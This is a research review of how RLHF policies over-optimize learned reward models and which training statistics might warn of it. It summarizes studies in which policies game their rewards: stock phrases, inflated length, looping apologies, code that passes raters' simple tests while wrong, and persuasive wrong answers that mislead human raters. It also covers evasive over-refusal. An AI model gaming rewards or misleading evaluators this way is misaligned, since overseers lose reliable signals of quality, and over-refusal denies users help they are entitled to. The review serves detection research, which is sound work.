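The data for the team's next reward model include comparisons between the authors' summaries and those from three policies trained against this one: 981 comparisons for a policy at 3.8 nats, 215 at 9.4 nats and 208 at 19 nats. With about 200 comparisons, a preference rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, large enough to hide a small decline.

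Extreme over-optimization is easy to see without statistics. The study includes eight summaries from an over-optimized policy that had moved 250 nats from its starting model, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the policies behind the main results. All eight summaries contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting" and the word "dumbass", and five end with "pls halp". They still convey the gist of each post.

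A repetition rate calculated within each summary would probably miss this, because the stock phrases recur across summaries but rarely within one. Distinct-n calculated over all the summaries together would fall sharply. Mean length would be less useful, because the task limits it and policies that labelers liked had already learned to write longer summaries.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found the same rise and fall in a general assistant. They had 16 crowdworkers compare pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions, trained a reward model on the choices, and then optimized a 7-billion-parameter model against it. To evaluate a policy, they had crowdworkers compare its answers to 805 instructions with those of OpenAI's Davinci003. The win rate rose with optimization and then fell, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The reinforcement learning runs lasted 390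 steps, but performance typically peaked very early. In a parallel run with simulated feedback, the best model came from step 40.

We can roughly estimate from these numbers how late such a panel would notice the decline. The best policy trained with reinforcement learning on human feedback won 55% of comparisons, about 11 points more than the starting model's 44%. The standard error is about 1.7 points for each win rate and about 2.4 points for the difference between two checkpoints. If the decline follows the reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues, the policy would have lost 1.2 points, or half a standard error, at 1.5 times the peak distance. The loss would reach 2 standard errors only at about 2.1 times the peak distance. Detecting the 1.2-point loss at 2 standard errors would take about 16 times as many comparisons, or about $4,000 per checkpoint at the study's price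 of $242 per 805 comparisons.

A check on length would have triggered an alarm long before that. Reinforcement learning increased the average answer from 278 characters to 637, far beyond the 30% change at which von Csefalvay recommends investigating, yet raters preferred the resulting policy to its starting point. They may have preferred it partly because its answers were longer. The small model did about as well against Davinci003 as ChatGPT did (55% and 53%). Dubois and colleagues think this is probably because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, while their raters favored longer ones.

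They also tried replacing the crowdworkers with a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did (65% and 66%). When this prompt supplied both the training labels and the final judgments, quality never declined. The researchers suspect that inconsistent human labels make the reward model easier to exploit. When they used a varied pool of AI annotators and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, the decline came back. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 would miss a decline people can see, because changing the labels also changed the policies. But a team that used GPT-4 for both would have concluded that it could safely train for much longer.

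Human judgments may themselves become noisier as training proceeds. When two of the labelers in the summarization study compared the same pair of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter starting model, they agreed 71% of the time. For pairs from the policy after reinforcement learning, they agreed 60% of the time, though the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. Some automatic measures also became less informative:

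| Rule for picking the better of two summaries | Agreement with labelers, starting model | Agreement with labelers, trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 57% | 56% |
| Copies more of the post | 56% | 53% |
| Overlaps more with the author's own summary | 57% | 50% |
| More probable under the starting model | 54% | 47% |
| Higher reward model score | 70% | 62% |

Length kept its slight relationship with human preference, but it was never much better than a coin toss.

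### Approval without improvement

In some failures, raters' approval never falls, so there is no point at which they notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studies such failures using tasks with known right answers to measure approval and correctness separately.

The raters for question answering were 35 people with experience in reading and answering questions, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each rater saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run it. For each task, raters judged the model's outputs on 250 questions, from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing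 which were which. They earned more for correct decisions.

The researchers trained one question-answering policy on a general reward model, built from users' choices on Chatbot Arena, and another on a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

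| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After task-specific training, the raters' error rate was above the 50% they would get by guessing between two answers. The programming raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

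The question-answering result may overstate the problem. The paper lists the question and the answer options as the policy's training input, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the policy had little chance to learn to find the right answer and could earn reward more easily by arguing more persuasively. But the programming policy did see the full problem, and its raters were fooled too. All the models had about 7 billion parameters, and raters might do better with more time.

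Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. These policies gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, this training did not improve the explanations, which left raters unsure. A team that chose between checkpoints by approval alone could therefore have picked a more persuasive policy over a more accurate one.

This complicates any test of a warning statistic, because raters would call one of the misleading runs healthy and count any alarm during it as false. To estimate error rates for such failures, researchers need tasks with known answers or experts with enough time to check.

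### Where reward models and people disagree

Drift in a statistic does harm when people don't share the reward model's preferences. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured human and reward model preferences on the same pairs of responses. They studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

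For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to contain more of the feature, then rewrite that version to contain less. Because both responses in a pair were rewritten, a side effect of rewriting is less likely to decide the comparison. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges came from an online panel, except for vagueness, where the questions were technical and the researchers judged the pairs themselves. The vagueness result is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary readers.

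Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Four public reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs. The rate was more than half for jargon and vagueness but about 15% for structure.

Disagreement alone doesn't predict drift, though. How often the reward models chose the response with more of the feature is a better guide:

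| Feature | Reward models chose more of it | Human majority chose more of it | Expected drift in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | About as often | Strong increase, mostly welcome |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Increase, unwelcome |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Increase, often unwelcome |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Little change |
| Sycophancy | Somewhat less often than people | About 50% | Little change or a slight decrease |

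List structure should change first and most, but it would be a poor warning sign because readers mostly like it. Length and vagueness look more useful because they raise reward-model scores but people don't prefer them. No simple count measures vagueness, though, and the researchers used a language model to label it in training data.

Jargon has one of the highest disagreement rates, but the reward models chose it about half the time, so training on their scores should do little to increase it. The models and people disagreed on more than 50% of pairs, compared with the roughly 49% expected if they had chosen independently at the rates in the table. The models had apparently learned nothing about when readers welcome technical language.

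This ranking is approximate because it counts only which response won, while drift also depends on the size of the score difference and how much the policy's own responses vary. The ranking also depends on the type of proxy. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Agreement with the user might therefore barely change when a team trains on one of these reward models but rise quickly when it uses an AI judge.

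The reward models' training data explain part of the pattern. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, people chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained any. In the controlled pairs, where little else differed, they chose it only 20.9% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon probably accompanies expertise, which is what readers want, so this would be an example of causal Goodhart.

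Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took comparisons from the training data in which neither response showed a given feature, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing response. They kept the original winner, so the new pairs trained the reward model not to favor the feature. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, with some ordinary comparisons mixed in for structure and jargon, reduced average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

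Almost all of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. For length it fell by 3 points, while for structure and sycophancy it rose by 4 or 5. With only 100 pairs per feature, none of these three changes is distinguishable from zero. The corrected models did choose the longer response less often, about 45% of the time instead of 60%. That should remove much of the upward pressure on length, but the researchers didn't test this by training a policy on the corrected models.

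### What raters see and what they miss

People easily notice refusals. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 outputs and another group rate the same outputs for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the prompt did. Raters also agreed most about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) and least about factual errors (0.64), which take effort to check. Counting refusals may therefore reveal a problem only slightly earlier than regularly reading outputs would, although a count can cover far more prompts.

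In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write in a particular style, such as cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. These are the percentages of responses in which each group found an error, leaving out refusals:

| Style | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Repetition: crowdworkers | Repetition: researchers |
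|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 3.2% | 15.2% |

Crowdworkers reported factual errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of that rate in authoritative ones. The authoritative answers contained more errors than the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers thought they contained fewer.

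This is a reason to track hedging even if hedging has no direct effect on quality. When a policy hedges less, its raters may be missing more of its mistakes, so a stable human rating would be less reassuring. Hosking and colleagues didn't count hedging words, so the link between a word list and missed errors is still untested. They did find that ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were strongly correlated (0.68), which suggests that training on human preferences could make a policy more assertive, the style in which raters miss the most errors. Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than the other models in the study at the same level of rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

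Raters missed most of the milder repetition in confident or complex prose, which is surprising because repetition seems easy to notice. They did notice extreme cases, and in the first experiment they preferred longer answers only up to the length at which repetition became a problem. Style doesn't affect a simple count of repetition, so a count could have an advantage here. The evidence is thin, since the researchers checked only about 300 responses across five styles, and 10.5% of the responses in one style is about six.

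A change of tone is easier to spot, as in the summaries that ended with "pls halp". Before OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, some of its expert testers likewise felt that the model was slightly off. People can have such reactions after reading a few outputs, without knowing the right answer.

Wrong answers with good arguments are much harder to catch. Before reinforcement learning, the question-answering model studied by Wen and colleagues often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when it was wrong, which made its errors easier to spot. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and its made-up evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all of the rater's tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of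 the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but raters could easily see its mistake.

The programs changed in ways that a script can measure, although length, repetition and refusals would reveal little about these failures. Incorrect programs from the trained policy had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests. The researchers compared only the start and end of training, so it is unknown whether the code became less readable before raters began accepting more wrong programs.

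## Length, repetition and lexical diversity in training runs

Most studies of response length also compare only the start and end of training. They can show how much length changed and whether the final answers were better, but not whether length or quality changed first. Studies that follow a statistic throughout a run mostly track entropy, which measures how unpredictable the policy's next word is.

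### How much of the reward gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people chose between answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply, following different instructions for each.

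Answers grew longer in all three settings. To find out how much of the gain in proxy reward came from length, the researchers grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward within each group before and after training. A policy that had only learned to write longer answers would show no gain within a group.

| Data | Mean length in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Correlation of reward with length | Win rate against starting model |
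|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 0.72 | 58% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 0.67 | 63% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 0.55 | 58% |

Few of the trained policy's WebGPT answers were short enough to fall in the same length group as the starting model's, so the 2% figure is uncertain. But runs with three times the KL penalty, which kept WebGPT answers much shorter, still gave only 15% for WebGPT, 19% for RLCD and 57% for Stack.

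The correlations are averages over sets of eight responses to the same prompt. According to the drift formula, length should grow most where its correlation with the reward is strongest, and percentage growth in the three settings follows that order. This is weak confirmation because there are only three settings and Stack answers were already close to the length limit.

The reward models gave length far more weight than the comparisons justified. In WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons, and that the comparisons they learned easily were mostly those where the longer answer had won.

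Judged quality rose in every setting, so a length alarm would have been false each time, provided the judge was right. The judge was a pool of prompted OpenAI models, which may themselves favor length. Another experiment suggests that such a bias doesn't explain everything. The researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length,

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

which is highest when a response has exactly L tokens. The resulting policies won 56% of comparisons with the starting model on WebGPT, 64% on RLCD and 59% on Stack, about the same as with learned rewards. On WebGPT their answers averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave even longer answers, at 141 tokens, but these won only 48%. Training toward a length had evidently changed something else that the judge liked.

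Repetitive padding moves a policy far from its starting point, so Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty pushed the policy toward adding descriptive detail instead. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

No countermeasure worked in every setting. One was to remove comparisons from the preference data until longer answers no longer won more often. On Stack, this shortened answers to 148 tokens, and they beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. The win rate was only 44% on RLCD, and on WebGPT the correction left the reward model barely better than chance. A length penalty kept the reward from rising in two of the three settings. The Stack result also shows that answers can improve when their length drops sharply.

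### Length early and late in training

Rafailov and colleagues measured how closely length tracks the reward that a DPO policy implies. For responses that each policy wrote to held-out prompts, they fitted the line

log(π(y)/π_0(y)) = γ × length(y) + error

The left side is the implied reward divided by the constant β. For each model size and checkpoint, they calculated R², the share of this quantity's variation that length accounts for. R² was higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and higher for all three sizes when the KL budget was small. They hypothesize that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features such as length.

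This would fit policies exploiting length early, since every run passes through small KL distances before large ones. Length could still keep growing later. Once a policy also exploits formatting or tone, the implied reward varies for more reasons, so R² falls even if γ stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which DPO policies wrote longer and longer answers throughout training, while their win rate stopped improving partway through. Because length rose both before and after the win rate leveled off, the rise itself didn't indicate when to stop.

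### A run in which longer answers were worse

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) provides the clearest case of harm. Its reward comes from demonstrations instead of comparisons. A small classifier learns to distinguish 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1 from the policy's own, and a response earns more reward the more it looks like a demonstration. The classifier uses eight features: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another model, the proportions of five topics, and length.

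They started from a 3-billion-parameter model they had already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, and trained it for 1,250 steps. They kept the classifier fixed in one run and repeatedly refitted it to the policy's recent answers in the other. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared the final answers with those of the original chat model.

| Policy | Mean length in tokens, first and last 50 steps | Win rate against the original chat model |
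|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 79.0% |
| After training on the fixed reward | 574 → 1,480 | 58.1% |
| After training on the refitted reward | 553 → 648 | 85.8% |

When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the policy trained on the new reward won 83.7% of comparisons. Length was therefore very likely what made the first run go wrong. However, they judged quality only at the end, so nobody knows whether the answers were already much longer when they started getting worse.

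The flaw was visible before training because the fixed classifier had positive weights on both length and its square. All else equal, the reward increased with length far beyond the demonstrations' average of 532 tokens. Most reward models have no such weights to inspect, but a team could get similar information by scoring responses of very different lengths.

Von Csefalvay's recommended threshold of 30% growth would correctly separate these two runs, but it does less well when the runs from Singhal and colleagues are included. The table also gives the ratio of the final mean length to the mean length in the data used to fit the reward, as a rough check for extrapolation.

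| Run | Growth in mean length | Final length relative to the reward's data | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted reward | 17% | 1.2 times | Rose |
| Stack | 27% | 1.1 times | Rose |
| RLCD | 59% | 2.1 times | Rose |
| WebGPT | 130% | 1.4 times | Rose |
| Fixed reward | 158% | 2.8 times | Fell |

The 30% threshold flags three runs, two of them wrongly. A threshold anywhere between 130% and 158%, or between 2.1 and 2.8 times, would classify all five runs correctly, but any such threshold is a guess because only one of the runs is bad.

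Wiliński and colleagues also tracked how often a held-out demonstration outscored one of the policy's answers. By the end of training, this happened about 8% of the time under the fixed reward and 54% under the refitted one. The check requires only reference answers and the reward model, not a judge. However, a policy that had truly surpassed the demonstrations would also produce a low rate.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) reports that the reward model scored responses to about 90% of newly collected prompts above a reference answer. When the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the reference, and that the problem became more frequent and more severe as the score rose.

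### Healthy growth, and decline without growth

Length also grows in training that is going well. *Long-MDR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer difficult questions by searching the web and inspecting images. The average number of tool calls rose from 14.3 in the first five steps to 21.7 in steps 21 to 25, and responses grew longer early on. Accuracy on a validation benchmark improved over the same period. Some of the growth occurred because the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 25 to 75 in stages.

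Attempts became longer and more accurate over this training run, but at every step, attempts with wrong answers used more tool calls on average than attempts with right ones. A team that looked at only one checkpoint would have concluded that longer attempts were worse.

Declines in quality without longer answers are harder to document. The over-optimized summaries that ended in "pls halp" are one example, but the task limited their length. The poor best-of-n answers that Coste and colleagues printed were short, but they printed only a few.

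*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers the best lead from full training runs on whether length can warn of over-optimization. It compares its own method with five others, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. Under plain PPO and one ensemble method, mean length climbed close to the generation limit. PPO with a KL penalty and a more cautious ensemble produced shorter answers, while length under the fifth method varied unpredictably. Most of the five methods over-optimized but only two came close to the length limit, so at least one over-optimized without nearing it. That run's answers may still have grown somewhat, so a length alarm might still have caught it.

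Dai and colleagues tracked another statistic that looks more promising. They gave the reward model a second output that predicts the next token as it would appear in the reward model's training data, and counted the tokens in each response to which this output assigned almost no probability. The proxy reward picked the better of two responses 72–76% of the time when the responses contained no such tokens, but only 58–62% when they did. The count rose sharply as over-optimization appeared under the older methods, but stayed low under their own method, which penalizes these tokens.

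Counting the unusual tokens in each response measures extrapolation much more directly than length does, and it takes little compute once the reward model has the extra output. However, the researchers report only that the count rose alongside over-optimization. They did not test whether it rose first. Longer answers would also raise the count even if unusual tokens became no more common, a problem that dividing by length would remove.

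### Repetition

None of these studies plots a repetition rate beside a quality curve, but theory gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose that responses which fall into a loop score higher than other responses by a fixed amount g, and that scores otherwise vary in the same way in both groups. The exponential reweighting that describes the trained policy then multiplies the odds of looping by e^(b·g), where b measures the strength of optimization. If one response in a thousand loops at the start, the share grows like this:

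| Share of responses that loop | Optimization needed, b × g |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 1% | 2.3 |
| 5% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 |

Like other rare behaviors, looping spreads slowly at first, but it is easy to detect while rare. When the true share of looping responses rises from 0.1% to 1%, the expected number in a sample of 500 rises from 0.5 to 5. If the share had stayed at 0.1%, a sample would contain five or more loops only about once in 6,000 checks. At 1%, the policy would be a third of the way, in log-odds, to looping half the time, but the loops would hardly affect average quality.

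On these assumptions, a repetition alarm would give useful warning of a decline caused by repetition, with few false alarms, but no warning of any other kind of decline. The calculation also assumes that the starting model already loops occasionally. Reinforcement learning can find a rewarded loop that the starting model would almost never write, and the alarm might then come with much less notice.

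*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the only practical account of timing. Its entry on repetition describes a reward that holds steady or rises while the text turns into loops or nonsense, usually between steps 50 and 150. An independent judge's score falls at the same time. The entry thus treats repetition as a symptom of the decline and gives no evidence that repetition appears before it.

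### Three kinds of diversity

Repetition is about sameness within a text. Entropy is about the policy's choices while it writes. At each position the policy assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and the entropy there is

H = −Σ p × ln p

Training software averages the next-token entropy over all positions in the policy's responses. An average of 0 means the policy gives one token all the probability at every position. If every position offered just two options, an average of 0.4 nats would correspond to an 86–14 probability split, and 0.05 nats to a 99–1 split. In real text, most tokens are nearly certain and a few are highly uncertain.

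Distinct-n, by contrast, depends only on the finished text, and variety across samples depends on how much responses to the same prompt differ. Entropy, distinct-n and variety across samples can give opposite results. A policy that always outputs the same paragraph of varied words has zero entropy and no variety across samples, but a high distinct-n. A policy that chooses every word at random from the same two equally likely words has an entropy of 0.69 nats per word and almost never repeats a long response, but its distinct-1 is close to zero.

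Entropy costs almost nothing during training, because the software already has the token probabilities. Someone who sees only the text can't calculate it.

In an influential 2023 study, Kirk and colleagues compared models trained with human feedback to models that had only learned from examples. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, the models trained with human feedback handled unfamiliar inputs better, but their outputs were significantly less diverse on several measures. The study showed that diversity can fall even in models that have improved.

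Shen and colleagues tracked entropy while training models with roughly 25 and 150 billion parameters, and found that it declined continuously. In their first large run, test scores rose until about step 3,500 and then gradually fell, as the policy learned to insert patterns that raised the reward without improving the answers. Entropy began falling thousands of steps before the scores did, but it also fell throughout the period when the model was improving, so an alarm triggered by the decline would have stopped training long before the best checkpoint.

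The timing of the peak also depended on the grading method. Scores kept improving throughout when a program checked the answer. They improved until about step 2,800 when a model compared the response with a known correct answer, and until about step 2,100 when the reward model had no correct answer for comparison. A steady decline in entropy doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Lower entropy isn't necessarily worse either. The researchers developed a new recipe that selected harder prompts and began with coding and mathematics. Its entropy was higher than the old recipe's on creative writing and role-play but lower on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The new recipe scored higher overall on their tests, including on coding and science. In human evaluations of the larger model, it scored 67.6, against 64.4 for the old recipe.

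### When a fall in entropy means trouble

Verma calls entropy the most predictive panel on a training dashboard and recommends intervening when it stays below 0.10 for about ten steps in a row. The guide's failure catalog lists these early signs:

| Failure | Early signs | Usual steps | Runs named in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Entropy slides from about 0.4 to below 0.05; responses to the same prompt become identical | 20–50 | SW1, with a 14-billion-parameter model |
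| Late collapse | About 80 stable steps, during which entropy quietly falls, then a sudden collapse | 80–200 | SW5 and SW6 |
| Length bias | Median length climbs while correctness stays flat | 100–200 | SW4 to SW6 |
| Repetition | Loops or nonsense while the reward holds or rises | 50–150 | None |

The first three entries are based largely on one series of six runs, SW1 to SW6, in which Verma trained models to fix software bugs. Verma also mentions a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. The entries don't include the number of healthy runs that showed the same signs, so they give no false-alarm rate. Verma presents the thresholds as starting points that each team should check for itself.

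Verma attributes the length bias to how the software averaged the training loss over tokens, which favored long correct answers. The recommended fix is to change the averaging and leave the reward as it is. As with ZAYA1-8B, a length alarm would indicate a real fault, but not one in the reward model.

According to Verma, in most failed runs where a program checks the answers, such panels show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. With a learned reward, the curve may never break. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so the lead time measured this way would be undefined.

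Tang and colleagues use a stricter rule, because they expect entropy to fall when a policy becomes confident in behavior that works. Let H(u) be the average entropy over a window of w updates ending at update u, and let a(u) be the average score for correct answers over the same window. The rule declares a collapse only if both of these conditions hold for several checks in a row:

H(u − w) − H(u) ≥ δ_H

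|a(u) − a(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

When entropy has dropped by at least δ_H while the score has changed by no more than δ_a, the system returns to a checkpoint from before the collapse and resumes training with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus.

Two of their runs show why the second condition matters. Entropy fell in both, but in the main run validation accuracy was still improving as it fell, while in another run, which allowed 75 tool calls from the start, accuracy declined.

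The researchers report one use of the rule, in which they resumed training from step 20. The resumed run reached a higher validation score than the original, but they changed two settings at once, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the rule. The limit on tool calls also affects the score. The resumed run's checkpoint scored 42.3% in validation with up to 75 calls and 35.7% in the final evaluation with up to 50.

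This rule detects stalled learning, not over-optimization. In the paper's setup, a(u) comes from an AI judge that compares each final answer with a known correct one, so it is fairly close to true quality. If a(u) came from an ordinary proxy reward instead, it would keep rising during over-optimization and the rule would never trigger.

A team could instead calculate a(u) from a small set of tasks with known answers. The rule might then trigger near the quality peak, where the curve is almost flat. The second condition uses an absolute value, so a rapid drop in quality doesn't count as a plateau. Changing the condition to a(u) − a(u − w) ≤ δ_a would cover both stalls and declines. But a team that measured a(u) this way at every check could decide when to stop without using entropy. Entropy would mainly help explain a stall, by suggesting whether the policy had stopped exploring and might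 improve again from an earlier checkpoint.

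## Refusals, hedging and agreement with the user in training runs

Refusals, hedges and agreement show whether the policy answers at all, how sure it sounds, and whether it sides with the user, while length, repetition and entropy describe the form of the text. Optimization can push each of the first three up or down, depending on which gets the higher reward, so an alarm has to detect changes in both directions. This reduces sensitivity only slightly, because the 1% threshold is 2.6 standard errors for a two-sided test and 2.3 for a one-sided test.

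### One decline, two directions

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained 52-billion-parameter models against several rewards and had crowdworkers compare snapshots from the runs. Two of the rewards came from human comparisons, one covering only helpfulness and the other covering both helpfulness and harmlessness. In both runs, the crowdworkers' harmlessness ratings fell late in training. The researchers suspect that the helpful-only policy became more willing to assist with dangerous requests, such as how to make anthrax, while the other policy became more evasive, giving canned replies like "I can't answer that". If so, an alarm based on refusal rate would have needed to trigger on both rises and falls to catch both declines.

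The evasive policy's ratings fell because crowdworkers had instructions to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were about equally harmless. When the team had collected comparisons for the reward model, it had asked only for the more harmless reply, which probably favored evasion. Anthropic makes the same point in a summary of the work, adding that an assistant that declined every question would be harmless and completely useless. A separate model that predicts harmfulness rated the evasive policy as less and less harmful during training, so crowdworkers might never have reported a decline under the old instructions.

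Bai and colleagues also trained policies on a reward whose harmlessness labels came from an AI judge following written principles. These policies were almost never evasive, but too much training made them harsh toward people who asked harmful questions, or led them to add the same reassurance to most replies. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Counting phrases that recur across replies would have detected the repeated reassurance, as with the summaries that ended in "pls halp", but counting refusals would not have.

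When the AI judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. To fit a 99% preference, a reward model needs a gap of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, between the scores of the two replies. Bai and colleagues restricted the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which lowers the largest gap to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Without this restriction, the gaps were larger and the policies learned to write more extreme replies.

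The study has human ratings for 24 snapshots, including those from the reinforcement learning runs, which is most of the data needed to measure lead time. But it doesn't report how many replies were evasive at each snapshot, so readers can't tell whether evasion rose before the ratings fell.

### Why one refusal rate is not enough

Refusing a harmful request is usually right and refusing a harmless one is usually wrong, so a single refusal rate mixes successes with failures. Let H be the refusal rate on harmful prompts, B the rate on benign ones, and h the share of harmful prompts in the test set. The overall rate is

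h × H + (1 − h) × B

Suppose half of the prompts are harmful, and the policy refuses 90% of the harmful prompts (H) and 5% of the benign ones (B), for an overall refusal rate of 47.5%. If H falls to 80% and B rises to 15%, the policy has become worse on both kinds of prompt, but the overall rate does not change. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) avoids this problem by plotting H and B separately across checkpoints.

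The two rates often rise together. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), training often reduces unsafe answers by teaching the model to refuse more broadly, so it also refuses harmless requests that share words with harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured this side effect while training three small models to refuse toxic prompts. The refusal rate reached about 10% on ordinary prompts in the early and middle phases, and passed 20% on harmless prompts that looked toxic. The models learned from examples of refusals, without a learned reward, so the measurements show how quickly over-refusal can develop but don't link it to over-optimization.

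Over-refusal is easiest to detect on harmless prompts that look toxic. Suppose training multiplies the odds of refusing by 4/3 on every harmless prompt. The refusal rate might then rise from 20% to 25% on the prompts that look toxic, but only from 2% to 2.6% on plainly harmless ones. With 500 prompts of each kind, the first change is 1.9 standard errors and the second is 0.7.

When a model refuses more often, tests that score only its answers can also miss the loss of usefulness. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on cultural questions. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, refusals rose over the stages of training while the accuracy of the remaining answers did not fall. Across all the models, the average accuracy score on the sensitive questions was 0.48 before any fine-tuning and 0.66 for the final versions.

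None of these results includes a lead time against human ratings. It would probably be short, because raters notice refusals so easily.

### A run that collapsed into apologies

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes a short case study of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies, which inflated its rewards, until the training run collapsed.

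Counting apologies would almost certainly have exposed this flaw, because the policy could exploit it only by apologizing. But the case study gives no apology rate, number of steps or human rating, so we can't tell whether the count would have revealed the flaw before it was obvious from a glance at the outputs. A refusal detector might also have raised an alarm, but by counting apologies as refusals, since phrase lists for refusals often include apologies.

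A team would also have to know in advance that apologies were worth counting. It could instead compare how often each common phrase appears in the policy's responses and in the starting model's. Testing 10,000 phrases at the 1% level would produce about 100 false alarms per checkpoint. Reducing this to one false alarm in ten checkpoints would require a threshold of about 4.4 standard errors. A stock phrase that spread from 1% to 20% of responses would still cross it easily, because in samples of 500 responses that rise is more than 10 standard errors. This search would work for apologies, the reassurances in *Constitutional AI* and "pls halp", but not for a change of stance that the policy expresses in many different wordings.

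Huang and colleagues also have data that could test such counts. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted policy responses by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. The policy's internal activations separated the two groups: average similarity was 0.67 among the exploiting responses, 0.75 among the normal ones and 0.45 between the groups. The same responses could be used to test how well a phrase count separates the two groups, but not how early in a run it would do so.

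### Why hedging usually falls

Reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty, a bias that Leng and colleagues described in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025). *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested this by adding hedges to the start of answers. All the reward models tested gave significantly higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to wrong answers with a hedge. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at identifying it fell by an average of 22.6%.

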